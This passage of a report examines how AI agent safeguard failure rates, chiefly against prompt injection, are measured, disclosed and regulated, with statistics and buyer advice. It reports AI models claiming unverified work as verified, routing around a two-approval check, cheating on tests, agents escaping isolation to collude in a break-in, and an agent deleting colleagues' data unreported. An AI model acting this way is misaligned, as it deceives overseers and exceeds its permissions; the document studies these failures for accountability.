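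The guarantee may also fail to hold outside the system it was built for. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that each run CaMeL, with some giving orders to others. Text that one agent handles as untrusted data can reach the next agent as an instruction from its user. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They tested every arrangement on 949 attacked tasks per model.

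| Model | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All three results for GPT-5.5 are 0 of 949, with the same confidence interval of 0% to 0.4%, but they support different claims. Without CaMeL, the zero means only that none of these attacks worked, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger ones might. With CaMeL in each agent, the zero hides a known gap, which the researchers had already exploited using another model. Only with multi-CaMeL is there an argument that injected text can't add actions anywhere in the group. (They tested it without any policies on data, so the argument doesn't cover a wrong address.)

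The assumptions are harder to satisfy in a browser. One page on a shopping site can contain the shop's own text, strangers' reviews and the user's private messages, and only the site's operator knows which is which. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the FIDES approach to browsers by relying on operators to label the parts of their pages and on users to list the sites they trust. If an operator marks a stranger's review as trusted, the protection fails for that review.

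In an unusually severe test, the researchers let the attacker dictate a model's output whenever the model had read untrusted content, so the result does not depend on the model's own resistance. None of the 56 attack scenarios succeeded with any of the five models. Against SOPGuard, an earlier defence that checks only data moving between sites, 53% to 73% succeeded.

However, SPIDES asks the user to approve any action that violates its policy, on average 1.84 times per completed task, and Zverev and colleagues assume the user always decides correctly. In practice, the testers in Anthropic's study refused only about 14% of clearly dangerous commands, so a tired user could approve an attack that the software had correctly stopped.

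### What the guarantees cost

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, acknowledges that its secure designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" (summarised in Willison, 2025). How much this limits an agent's usefulness varies widely.

In the FIDES test, an unprotected agent completed about 82% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks when nobody was attacking it. With the policy checks, the ordinary agent completed 41% and FIDES completed 52%. Part of this loss is deliberate. In about a fifth of the tasks, what the agent must do depends on something it reads, such as instructions in a file. FIDES blocks many of these tasks because injection attacks also work by getting the agent to follow instructions in what it reads.

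The rest of the loss comes from models handling the restrictions badly, which is less of a problem with stronger models. On a benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest.

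Developers can run CaMeL with or without its policies on data, so its figures depend on the setting used. Garby and colleagues report that switching the policy checks on halves the share of banking tasks that CaMeL completes. A seller could truthfully quote the security of one setting and the usefulness of the other. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper about a competing system, reports a rerun of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The rerun used an adapted version of CaMeL, and competitors have little reason to make it perform as well as it can.

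For computer use, Foerster and colleagues say that their design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected, the protected agent completed 62 (57%) within five attempts and 31 (28%) on the first.

Browser tasks look more promising. SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of its 56 harmless tasks, depending on the model, and on two of the five models it did better than every other arrangement tested, including no defence. This was partly because hiding private attachments from the model avoided some mistaken refusals. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* cites an analysis which found that 81% of the tasks in the WebArena benchmark could run as a fixed program, with no language model reading live pages. That figure counts the tasks that suit the design in principle, and an agent may complete far fewer.

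### Has Opus 5 solved browser injection?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on Anthropic's result of 0 broken scenarios out of 129 with auto mode on. This result is a very large reduction rather than elimination. The Decoder notes that an attacker has to beat both of auto mode's layers, which is a good reason to expect few attacks to succeed. But both layers rely on models that sometimes make mistakes, and Anthropic gives no argument that getting past both is impossible.

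Seven months earlier, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) had called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. It announced an update to the company's browser agent. OpenAI's automated attacker had found a new class of injections, including strategies that hadn't come up in human testing or outside reports.

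OpenAI's statement is a forecast, and a later result could in principle overturn it. But OpenAI based it on attackers continuing to adapt, and a test on 129 scenarios can't show that they will find no new attacks that work. OpenAI also wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". SPIDES has since provided a deterministic guarantee for browsers, under assumptions about labels and users that few websites or people would meet today. To show that Opus 5 had solved the problem, Anthropic would need a similar guarantee with assumptions that hold in its actual product.

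### Six thousand failed attempts

A public challenge produced an even longer run without a failure. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. After 6,000 attempts nobody had succeeded. (The flood of email did get his Google account suspended.)

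Willison took this as a sign that the developers' training against prompt injection works. He still advised against using such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

The rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.05% if the 6,000 attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, but they probably weren't typical. Contestants averaged about three attempts, which left little room to refine an attack, and all faced the same assistant with the same instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence about how an assistant with different tools or a different owner would fare.

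Even 0.05% can be a lot. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts times the success rate:

1,000,000 × 0.0005 = 500

If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success passes 50% after about 1,400 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below one in a million, a company would need three million independent attempts without one succeeding, about 11 times as many as participants made in the Gray Swan competition.

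Successful attacks may also cluster. An attacker who finds an injection that works can send it to thousands of other users of the same agent, and those copies could succeed far more often than 0.05% of the time. Willison made this point in 2025 when he called 99% "a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

### When a small failure rate is acceptable

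A company's agent may handle a million tasks a year but face far fewer attacks. If one task in 10,000 contains an attack, the agent faces 100 attacks a year. At a success rate of 0.05%, the company would expect one success in 20 years. This estimate could be badly wrong if an attacker targets the company specifically, but many companies will never face enough attacks to make a 0.05% success rate alarming.

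The damage per success matters just as much. If an injection makes an agent put a support request in the wrong queue, and each correction costs $20, 500 successes cost $10,000. If each success sends $20,000 to a thief, the same 500 cost $10 million. A company could reasonably accept the first loss in exchange for an agent that completes far more tasks than a restricted one. This calculation works badly for irreversible harm, such as the publication of medical records, because no later saving makes up for it.

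By June 2026 Willison was warning about irreversible damage, a narrower claim than his remark about the failing grade. The narrower claim is more convincing. Companies tolerate spam filters that miss some spam because a missed message usually does little harm.

Keeping a person in charge doesn't bring the failure rate to zero either, because even experts make mistakes. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged. An agent's small failure rate should therefore be compared with how people actually perform, including how often they click "approve" without reading.

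A company can apply different standards to different things an agent does. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: an agent processing somebody's information should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, an agent would have no access to the payment system while reading email from strangers. OpenAI similarly advises people to keep its browser agent logged out of their accounts unless a task requires logging in. Both measures limit what an attacker gains by fooling the model, though neither makes it harder to fool. The company can then rely on a classifier to sort support requests and still require every payment to pass a fixed rule.

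## Why publish the cases that failed, and who has to?

A failing case is a recorded instance of a control failing, with enough detail to judge what went wrong. A failure rate counts these cases but leaves out the detail, some of which matters a great deal to buyers and regulators.

### What the cases show

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic published excerpts from five sessions that went wrong. (The two are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards because it is on general release.) The five were among 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version inside the company. Anthropic had Claude search the transcripts for clear problems and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. It then grouped the problems by type and picked examples.

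| What Claude did | Type of failure | Count in 886 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Called a software release healthy after checking for only one kind of error | Stating an unverified guess as fact | 41 |
| Called a revenue report "verified end-to-end" without running it | Reporting work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 |
| Tried to credit its own code to the user, so that one approval would do instead of two | Working around a block | 9 |
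| Built a tool that could have disrupted the user's video meeting, though its notes contained a safe method | Ignoring an instruction or required step | 4 |
| Reported a security flaw on the strength of a test it hadn't run | Inventing details | 3 |

These are 73 uses, or about 8%, if no use falls into two groups. They varied widely in severity. The revenue report failed as soon as the user ran it, so the false assurance did little harm. With the software release, Claude was still reporting no cause for alarm an hour later, while errors accumulated under names it hadn't searched for. After people noticed the incident, Claude underestimated the number of errors by a factor of 20.

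Attack success rates leave out severity in the same way. Dziemian and colleagues describe two harmful actions from their competition. One agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses it, and another inserts a backdoor into a company's code. Each would count as one successful attack in the same rate.

Published cases also show which kinds of task the failures cluster in. Anthropic doesn't say what Claude Opus 5 was doing in the one computer-use scenario that attackers broke. A company that uses the agent for the same kind of work faces a much higher risk than the published 0.54% and has no way of knowing that it does.

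If the failed cases are published, readers can check the scoring. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, audited 1,518 records of 22 models attempting cybersecurity exercises. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but solved only 26.1% honestly. The other passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. These scores measure ability, not failure rates, but an automatic scorer can be just as wrong about whether an attack worked.

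The mistakes in that audit were among the passes. If a developer publishes only the failures its scorer recorded, readers can't find the ones the scorer missed, so they also need a random sample of the apparent successes. Reading the recorded failures takes little time when a control works well. One person could get through the 15 or so from the Opus 5 computer-use test in a day or two.

Finally, cases help show whether a fix holds. Kouremetis told the models not to cheat, with increasingly stern warnings, and the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the records show that the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure, and that four models cheated more under some of the warnings. A developer who then blocked web access would have been fixing the part of the problem that was already shrinking.

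Anthropic's case of the miscredited code raises a similar doubt. A permission check blocked the attempt, but Claude was following a note it had written in an earlier session, instructing itself to always credit its work to the user. Unless somebody deletes the note, Claude may try again in the next session. A count of blocked attempts would record only that the check worked.

### Selective reporting

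A developer can mislead readers without writing a false sentence, by running many tests and publishing the good ones. Suppose a filter lets through 5% of attacks, and its developer runs 20 separate tests of 100 attacks each. Any one test has a 3.7% chance of recording no more than one failure. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.037)^20 ≈ 53%

The developer has a better than even chance of truthfully reporting that at most one attack in 100 got through. The rate across all 2,000 attacks would have been close to 5%. A reader who sees only the best test can't detect the problem, because nothing is wrong with that test.

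The tests don't have to be repeats. A developer could also try several surfaces, attackers and judges and print the most flattering combination.

Developers can also choose which cases to publish, and a failure that looks like an admission may support the company's argument. Anthropic published its five transcripts to support its claim that Mythos 5 can't yet replace the company's research staff. A model that could would cross a risk threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The failures were therefore evidence that the model was less dangerous, and Anthropic calls them a significant reason for its conclusion. That doesn't make the transcripts misleading, but a company has less reason to publish failures that count against a release.

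Anthropic says it chose the five cases for severity, representativeness, breadth and ease of understanding. It also gives the size of each group, so readers don't mistake the most dramatic case for the most common one. These counts may be too low, though. In the same card, Anthropic describes four sessions it chose as typical because the value of their work scored near the middle. In one, Claude called a change "verified by tonight's run" although it had altered the code after the run, and it overwrote work from a parallel session. Anthropic rates that session "largely successful". One session is weak evidence, but if mistakes like these are ordinary, the screening probably missed some of them.

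Developers can best guard against selective reporting by publishing a list of tests before running them, then publishing the results of every test on the list. A developer that drops a test should say so and explain why, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they retired prompt injection tests that had become too easy. When developers publish individual cases, the equivalent safeguard is to choose them at random.

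### A check for omissions

In July 2026 Anthropic tried a different protection for its Claude Opus 5 system card. It gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section, which covers bad behaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving users. Mythos 5 could also read many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, including the vast majority of the discussion behind the section, and send subagents (other copies of Claude) to check particular points. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out staff concerns, and requested a summary fit for publication.

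Mythos 5 judged the draft honest and often self-critical, but flagged two main shortcomings. The draft didn't cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, although internal reports and early measurements suggested that it can pass those agents' claims on to users without verifying them. The section on pilot use also understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 makes a confident claim and later retracts it.

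Anthropic says it revised the draft in response, but doesn't list the revisions. It also says it plans to study work with multiple agents. The published summary of informal feedback mentions unsupported claims "often followed by theatrical retractions", but gives no rate for them.

A review like this can catch a gap between what a company's staff tell each other and what the company tells the public. Both shortfalls were gaps of that kind, and an outsider reading the draft could not have found them. But the reviewer can't find a result that nobody discussed in the channels it reads, or notice a missing test that nobody thought of running.

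It also worked under restrictions. Anthropic told it that the company didn't want to disclose competitively sensitive information, draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it couldn't substantiate. These limits are sensible, but a less scrupulous company could cite the same reasons to leave out an embarrassing result, and readers couldn't tell.

The reviewer, Mythos 5, also makes mistakes. In the June transcript about the software release, it repeated a subagent's claim that an alert belonged to the incident, even though the alert had gone off before the release. It later flagged the same fault in Opus 5, and it had subagents available for that review. Anthropic could measure the check's miss rate, which is otherwise unknown, by removing known concerns from a draft and counting how many Mythos 5 fails to flag as missing.

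The review covered only the alignment section. Anthropic's prompt injection rates are in a separate section on agents, so the review does not show whether the company reported every prompt injection test.

### Could published cases help attackers?

Publishing a working attack is dangerous while products remain vulnerable to it. The usual answer is to delay publication until the developer has fixed the weakness, but one developer's fix doesn't protect other developers' products, and the attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition often worked on other models too. A safe delay would have to last until every affected developer had fixed the weakness.

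Dziemian and colleagues instead gave each group a different amount of data. They published 95 of the 8,648 successful attacks, about 1%. All 95 had worked on Qwen, a model with downloadable weights, and none had carried over to a closed model. They also published the test environment, so that researchers can try their own attacks, and they offer to run models on the full benchmark. Each participating developer got the attacks on its own models and on open ones. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received everything.

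This arrangement protects users, but the attacks that are safe to publish are the least informative about the strongest models. Nobody can use those 95 attacks to check the 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5. The two government institutes can check it, so the public has to rely on them to report any problems.

A buyer can often learn most of what a transcript would show from a description of the types of failure. Anthropic, for example, explained that auto mode's misses came mainly from misjudging what the user had agreed to. That explanation doesn't show anyone how to carry out an attack, but it gives a company a good reason to word its instructions carefully.

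Developers can also show the full records to vetted outsiders who then publish their conclusions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other communicated on a message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. METR states that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions other than those noted in the text.

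The investigators depended on OpenAI to choose the transcripts. They had planned one two-day visit, but in early drafts they questioned how OpenAI had assembled the datasets and noted that the material was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set. That reflects well on OpenAI, but it also shows that vetted reviewers need to ask what is missing as well as study what they are given.

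Many failing cases, including the five from Mythos 5, involve no attacker, so this objection doesn't apply to them. The obstacle to publishing them is confidentiality, because the records come from real work. Anthropic used its own employees' sessions and replaced names and internal details with placeholders, which would be harder to do with customers' data.

### Could developers train on them?

Once a case is public, developers can train on it, either deliberately or because it appears in text collected from the web. Their models may then pass the test without becoming safer in other cases. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, keeps its test items private for this reason.

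But complete secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the cases make sense. It is better to publish some of them and hold back the rest. Suppose an outside tester has 200 failing cases and publishes 100 of them, chosen at random. If the next version of the control fails on two of the published cases and three of the hidden ones, the fix works for cases of that kind. If it fails on two published cases and 40 hidden ones, the developer has mostly fixed just the published examples. The gap between the two failure rates measures how much of the improvement extends beyond the published cases, which neither a fully public nor a fully private test can do.

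Apollo Research, which tested auto mode for Anthropic, similarly withheld a second set of attacks from the company. Hidden cases go out of date as attacks and models change. Dziemian and colleagues hope to run new competitions every quarter.

### Is candour punished?

A developer that publishes bad results makes them easy for others to write about. VentureBeat opens its comparison of four developers with Anthropic's 31.5%, and its caption for Anthropic's table says the browser agent "got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged". Google, which gave no figure, gets a paragraph further down. The article is favourable to Anthropic, but a reader in a hurry is more likely to remember the 31.5% than Google's missing figure.

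*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an article subtitled "When the Strongest AI Starts Lying, Slacking, and Bypassing Rules", treated the five transcripts more harshly, though its summary also mentions the model's benchmark results and useful work. Nobody could write such an article about a developer that kept its transcripts private.

Candour also distorts the public record, because companies that publish more of their failures can look less safe. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, found by an AI agent told to search for them. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and none from Google. These counts reflect how much each company publishes, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents behave worst or that Google's never misbehave.

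This objection describes the incentives well, though the evidence is about headlines, not lost customers. Candid reporting can also bring good headlines, such as The Decoder's about Opus 5 in the browser, which was based on the same kind of detailed table as the 31.5% figure.

Criticism can also lead to a better product. The Fable 5 card disclosed that the model would give less effective help with requests to develop competing frontier models. The day after the card came out, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage. By the following day, Anthropic had changed the safeguard to hand such requests to an Opus model instead. The card's changelog gives no reason for the change, but the timing suggests that the criticism contributed.

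No single company can remove the disadvantage of going first. A rule that applies to all of them could.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules or guidance cover disclosure by developers of the most advanced models, but none requires every developer to publish a particular failure rate.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Rate | Method | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way of meeting binding duties | Test results, to the EU's AI Office | Yes, to the AI Office | Random samples from tests, and serious incidents, to the AI Office |
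| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Summary of risk assessments, to the public | In outline, to the public | Serious incidents only, to the state |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | None prescribed | Safety protocols, to the public | Serious incidents only, to the state |
| UK AI Security Institute's principles | Voluntary guidance | None prescribed | Advice on how to evaluate safeguards | None required |

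#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil them, but companies may choose another, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*.

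Before releasing each such model, a company that has signed the Code must send a report on it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The report must cover how the company identified, analysed and reduced the risks, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise the importance of "continuously assessing" whether their safeguards work.

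The Code comes closer than the other three to requiring cases. For each relevant test, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The company can't pick flattering ones, which is an advantage over Anthropic's five transcripts. But five samples will rarely include a failure. If a control fails 1% of the time, the chance that at least one sample shows a failure is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. The samples are therefore much more useful for checking that a test makes sense than for studying how the control fails. The public gets at most a summary of the report, from which the company may remove sensitive details.

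Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

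Signatories must also report serious incidents. According to BCLP, they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The break-in at Hugging Face happened a few weeks before enforcement began. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

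#### California, New York and Britain

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't require them to publish transcripts or individual test failures.

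SB 53 partly addresses selective reporting by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that ran 20 tests of a safeguard against biological weapons and published only the best result might break that rule. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A leak of one company's files by an email agent would fall far short of that threshold.

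New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of establishing that one occurred.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. It recommends that developers state what their safeguards are supposed to achieve, gather evidence on whether they do, and plan how to reassess them after release. This is the only one of the four documents devoted entirely to testing safeguards, but it is not binding.

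Anthropic says its compliance framework covers both SB 53 and the EU Code. These rules didn't require Anthropic to publish its browser agent's 31.5% failure rate. Google chose not to publish such a rate, which the rules also allowed. Consumer-protection law doesn't require disclosure either, because it punishes deceptive claims, and a company that publishes no rate hasn't made one.

### Publication by outsiders

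Outside testers can publish results whether or not the developer wants them published. For example, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not disclose this when asked.

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by fooling the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

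In one failing case that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A manager reading this case can see that "cheating" here includes damage to colleagues' work, which few people would guess from the benchmark's name.

The headline rates are averages over the 25 scenarios. Astra's 0.8% could come entirely from one scenario in which it cheated in 20% of runs. Gray Swan publishes the data for each model and environment for free, so readers can check whether the cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios. The data also help readers judge the uncertainty in the rates, which is considerable. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

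Gray Swan says it publishes every result. This is a strong answer to selective reporting, because developers don't decide which results appear. The main weakness is that the test items are private, so outsiders can't check them for scoring mistakes. Gray Swan invites people to report errors and keeps a public log of changes, but this helps only with mistakes people can see.

Another concern is that Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, although it pays for its public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest. It is also working with the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. There is no sign that this has led to more favorable results for Nvidia, since its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL has a 94.3% attack success rate on the prompt injection benchmark when the attacker gets 15 tries.

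Other evaluators have similar ties. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, says in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that it received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees. It accepts no funding that gives the funder editorial control, and promises to disclose whether a developer paid for an evaluation. METR took no payment for its work at OpenAI, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

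Transluce designed its policy to match AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large gaps. He writes that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also points out that the standard can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

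Bak-Coleman calls such evaluations "clearly captured", but a list of loopholes shows only that bias could go unnoticed, not that it occurred. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was unflattering to OpenAI. His point about access is harder to answer. METR could study the transcripts only because OpenAI let it in, and disclosing who paid for what doesn't change that. The European Commission is in a stronger position because, as a regulator, it can now demand access to a model even if the provider disliked its last report.

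## What should a buyer ask for when a rate is quoted?

No rule requires every seller to publish a failure rate, so buyers usually have to ask for the details. The table lists nine questions, most valuable first. The sample answers are all about one invented product, a filter whose seller says it "blocks 99.5% of attacks".

| Question | Reason to ask | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
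| 1. How many attacks succeeded, out of how many? | A percentage alone doesn't show how uncertain it is | 5 of 1,000 attempts, in 4 of 100 scenarios | "Over 99% blocked" |
| 2. On which surface? | Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8's published failure rate was over four times as high in a browser as in coding | An assistant that reads a shared mailbox and sends replies | "Enterprise AI workloads" |
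| 3. How many succeeded with the safeguard off? | The model may resist most attacks by itself | 20 of the same 1,000 attempts | "We test the full platform" |
| 4. Who attacked, and with how many tries? | Attackers who adapt usually do better than a fixed list | Professional testers who saw each result, with ten tries per scenario | "Thousands of known attacks" |
| 5. Who ran the test, and who paid? | A seller who controls the test can choose the result | An outside laboratory chose the attacks, and we paid it | "Independently validated" |
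| 6. Which version, and when? | Sellers often change models and filters | Version 3.2, default settings, October 2026 | "Our latest engine" |
| 7. How many harmless items did it block? | A filter that blocks everything never misses an attack | 40 of 10,000 ordinary emails | "Minimal disruption" |
| 8. Which results got worse? | Sellers tend to leave these out | 2.0% of attacks in German succeed, up from 1.1% in version 3.1 | "Every release improves" |
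| 9. May we read the failing cases? | They show how serious the failures were and what caused them | All five transcripts, under a confidentiality agreement | "That would help attackers" |

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of attempts and failures, so a seller who won't provide both is hiding something or repeating a figure it can't support. It is normal for the seller to pay for a test, and this is no reason to reject it. It matters more whether the tester chose the attacks and was free to report a bad result.

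VentureBeat ended its comparison of four developers with similar advice. It tells buyers to sort their agents by surface and treat any surface without a published rate as untested. It also tells them to ask for rates with and without safeguards, and to get written confirmation of which rate applies to their own integration. Finally, it recommends that buyers run their own test and not deploy any agent that misses a pass threshold. The advice is sound but omits false positives and the number of trials, which matters because 20 attacks, for example, are too few to show that an agent meets a 1% threshold.

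### "Blocks 99.5% of attacks"

Suppose an online retailer is considering this filter for an assistant that answers customers. The assistant reads 400,000 emails a year, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to $200.

If the filter blocks 99.5% of attacks, 0.5% get through, or one in 200. The seller's counts, five successful attacks in 1,000 attempts, give an exact 95% interval of 0.2% to 1.2% for the share that get through. One successful attack in 200 attempts would have given the same 99.5%, but the interval would have extended to 2.8%.

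Even the interval for 1,000 attempts is probably too narrow, because the testers tried each of 100 scenarios ten times. They broke four scenarios, so an attacker with ten tries succeeds about 4% of the time, eight times the rate for a single try. The interval for the 4% figure is 1.1% to 9.9%.

A buyer can learn little from the seller's data about an attacker who gets 200 tries. More tries can't reduce the share of scenarios that break, so 4% is a reasonable minimum. The formula for repeated tries gives 63%, which is probably too high. A retailer that expects such attackers should ask for a test with 200 tries.

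The advertised 99.5% describes the model and the filter together. With the filter off, only 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, so 98% failed against the model alone. If the five successes with the filter on were among those 20, the filter stopped 15 of the 20 attacks that would otherwise have worked, or 75%. The interval around that figure is 51% to 91%, even if the 20 attacks were independent.

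#### From a rate to yearly incidents

The retailer can now multiply the failure rate by the number of attacks it expects. It guesses that one email in 1,000 contains an attack, or 400 a year, and adds a low and a high case because the guess could be badly wrong.

| Case | Attacks a year | Share that succeed | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Middle | 400 | 0.5% | 2 |
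| High | 4,000 | 1.2% | 48 |

Between the low and high cases, the failure rate varies sixfold and the number of attacks 40-fold. The retailer would therefore gain more from studying its own mail than from a more precise failure rate. It could let the filter flag emails for a month without blocking them, and have someone read the flagged ones. At the seller's false positive rate of 0.4%, a month's 33,000 emails would produce about 130 false alarms, along with the attacks the filter detected. The count would omit any attacks the filter missed, but it would be much better than a guess.

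#### From incidents to money

In the middle case, eight attacks a year would succeed without the filter and two with it. If the worst a successful attack can do is trigger a $200 refund, the filter saves $1,200 a year. It also blocks about 1,600 harmless emails. If each takes $5 of staff time to sort out, the false alarms cost $8,000 a year, so the retailer would lose money on the filter even if it were free. The savings would exceed that cost only above roughly 2,700 attacks a year.

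The result is very different if the assistant can also export the customer database, and a leak would cost $500,000. The filter would prevent six leaks a year, saving $3 million, but the two attacks that still succeed would cost $1 million a year, which no sensible retailer would accept. The retailer should remove the assistant's permission to export the database, whether or not it buys the filter.

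### How large should the buyer's own test be?

A safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.5% has just under a 5% chance of withstanding all of 598 independent attacks. A test of that size with no failures therefore supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.5%. The next table gives the number of trials needed for other rates and for tests that allow one or two failures.

| Claim to support | Trials, no failures allowed | Trials, one allowed | Trials, two allowed |
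|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A longer test can be a better choice than the shortest one, which rejects many good products. A filter with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the buyer's 0.5% limit, has only a 55% chance of passing the shortest test, which is 598 attacks with no failures allowed. Its chance rises to 87% with 1,258 attacks and two failures allowed. A filter with a true rate of 0.5% still has only about a 5% chance of passing the longer test.

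The buyer has to choose how many trials to run and how many failures to allow before testing starts. If it keeps adding trials until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. It should also restart the test if the seller changes the filter partway through.

The trials must be independent too. If the buyer writes 60 attacks and makes ten small variations of each, the test may provide little more evidence than 60 trials would.

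### Why do the buyer's own attacks and permissions matter more?

A larger sample makes a rate more precise, but only for the situation tested. If the seller had made 100,000 independent attempts with the same failure rate, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.46% to 0.55%. But the tested assistant could only send replies, and the testers never tried to obtain a refund, so more attempts of this kind wouldn't show how often an attacker could get one. Sixty attacks aimed at the retailer's refund tool would be more useful.

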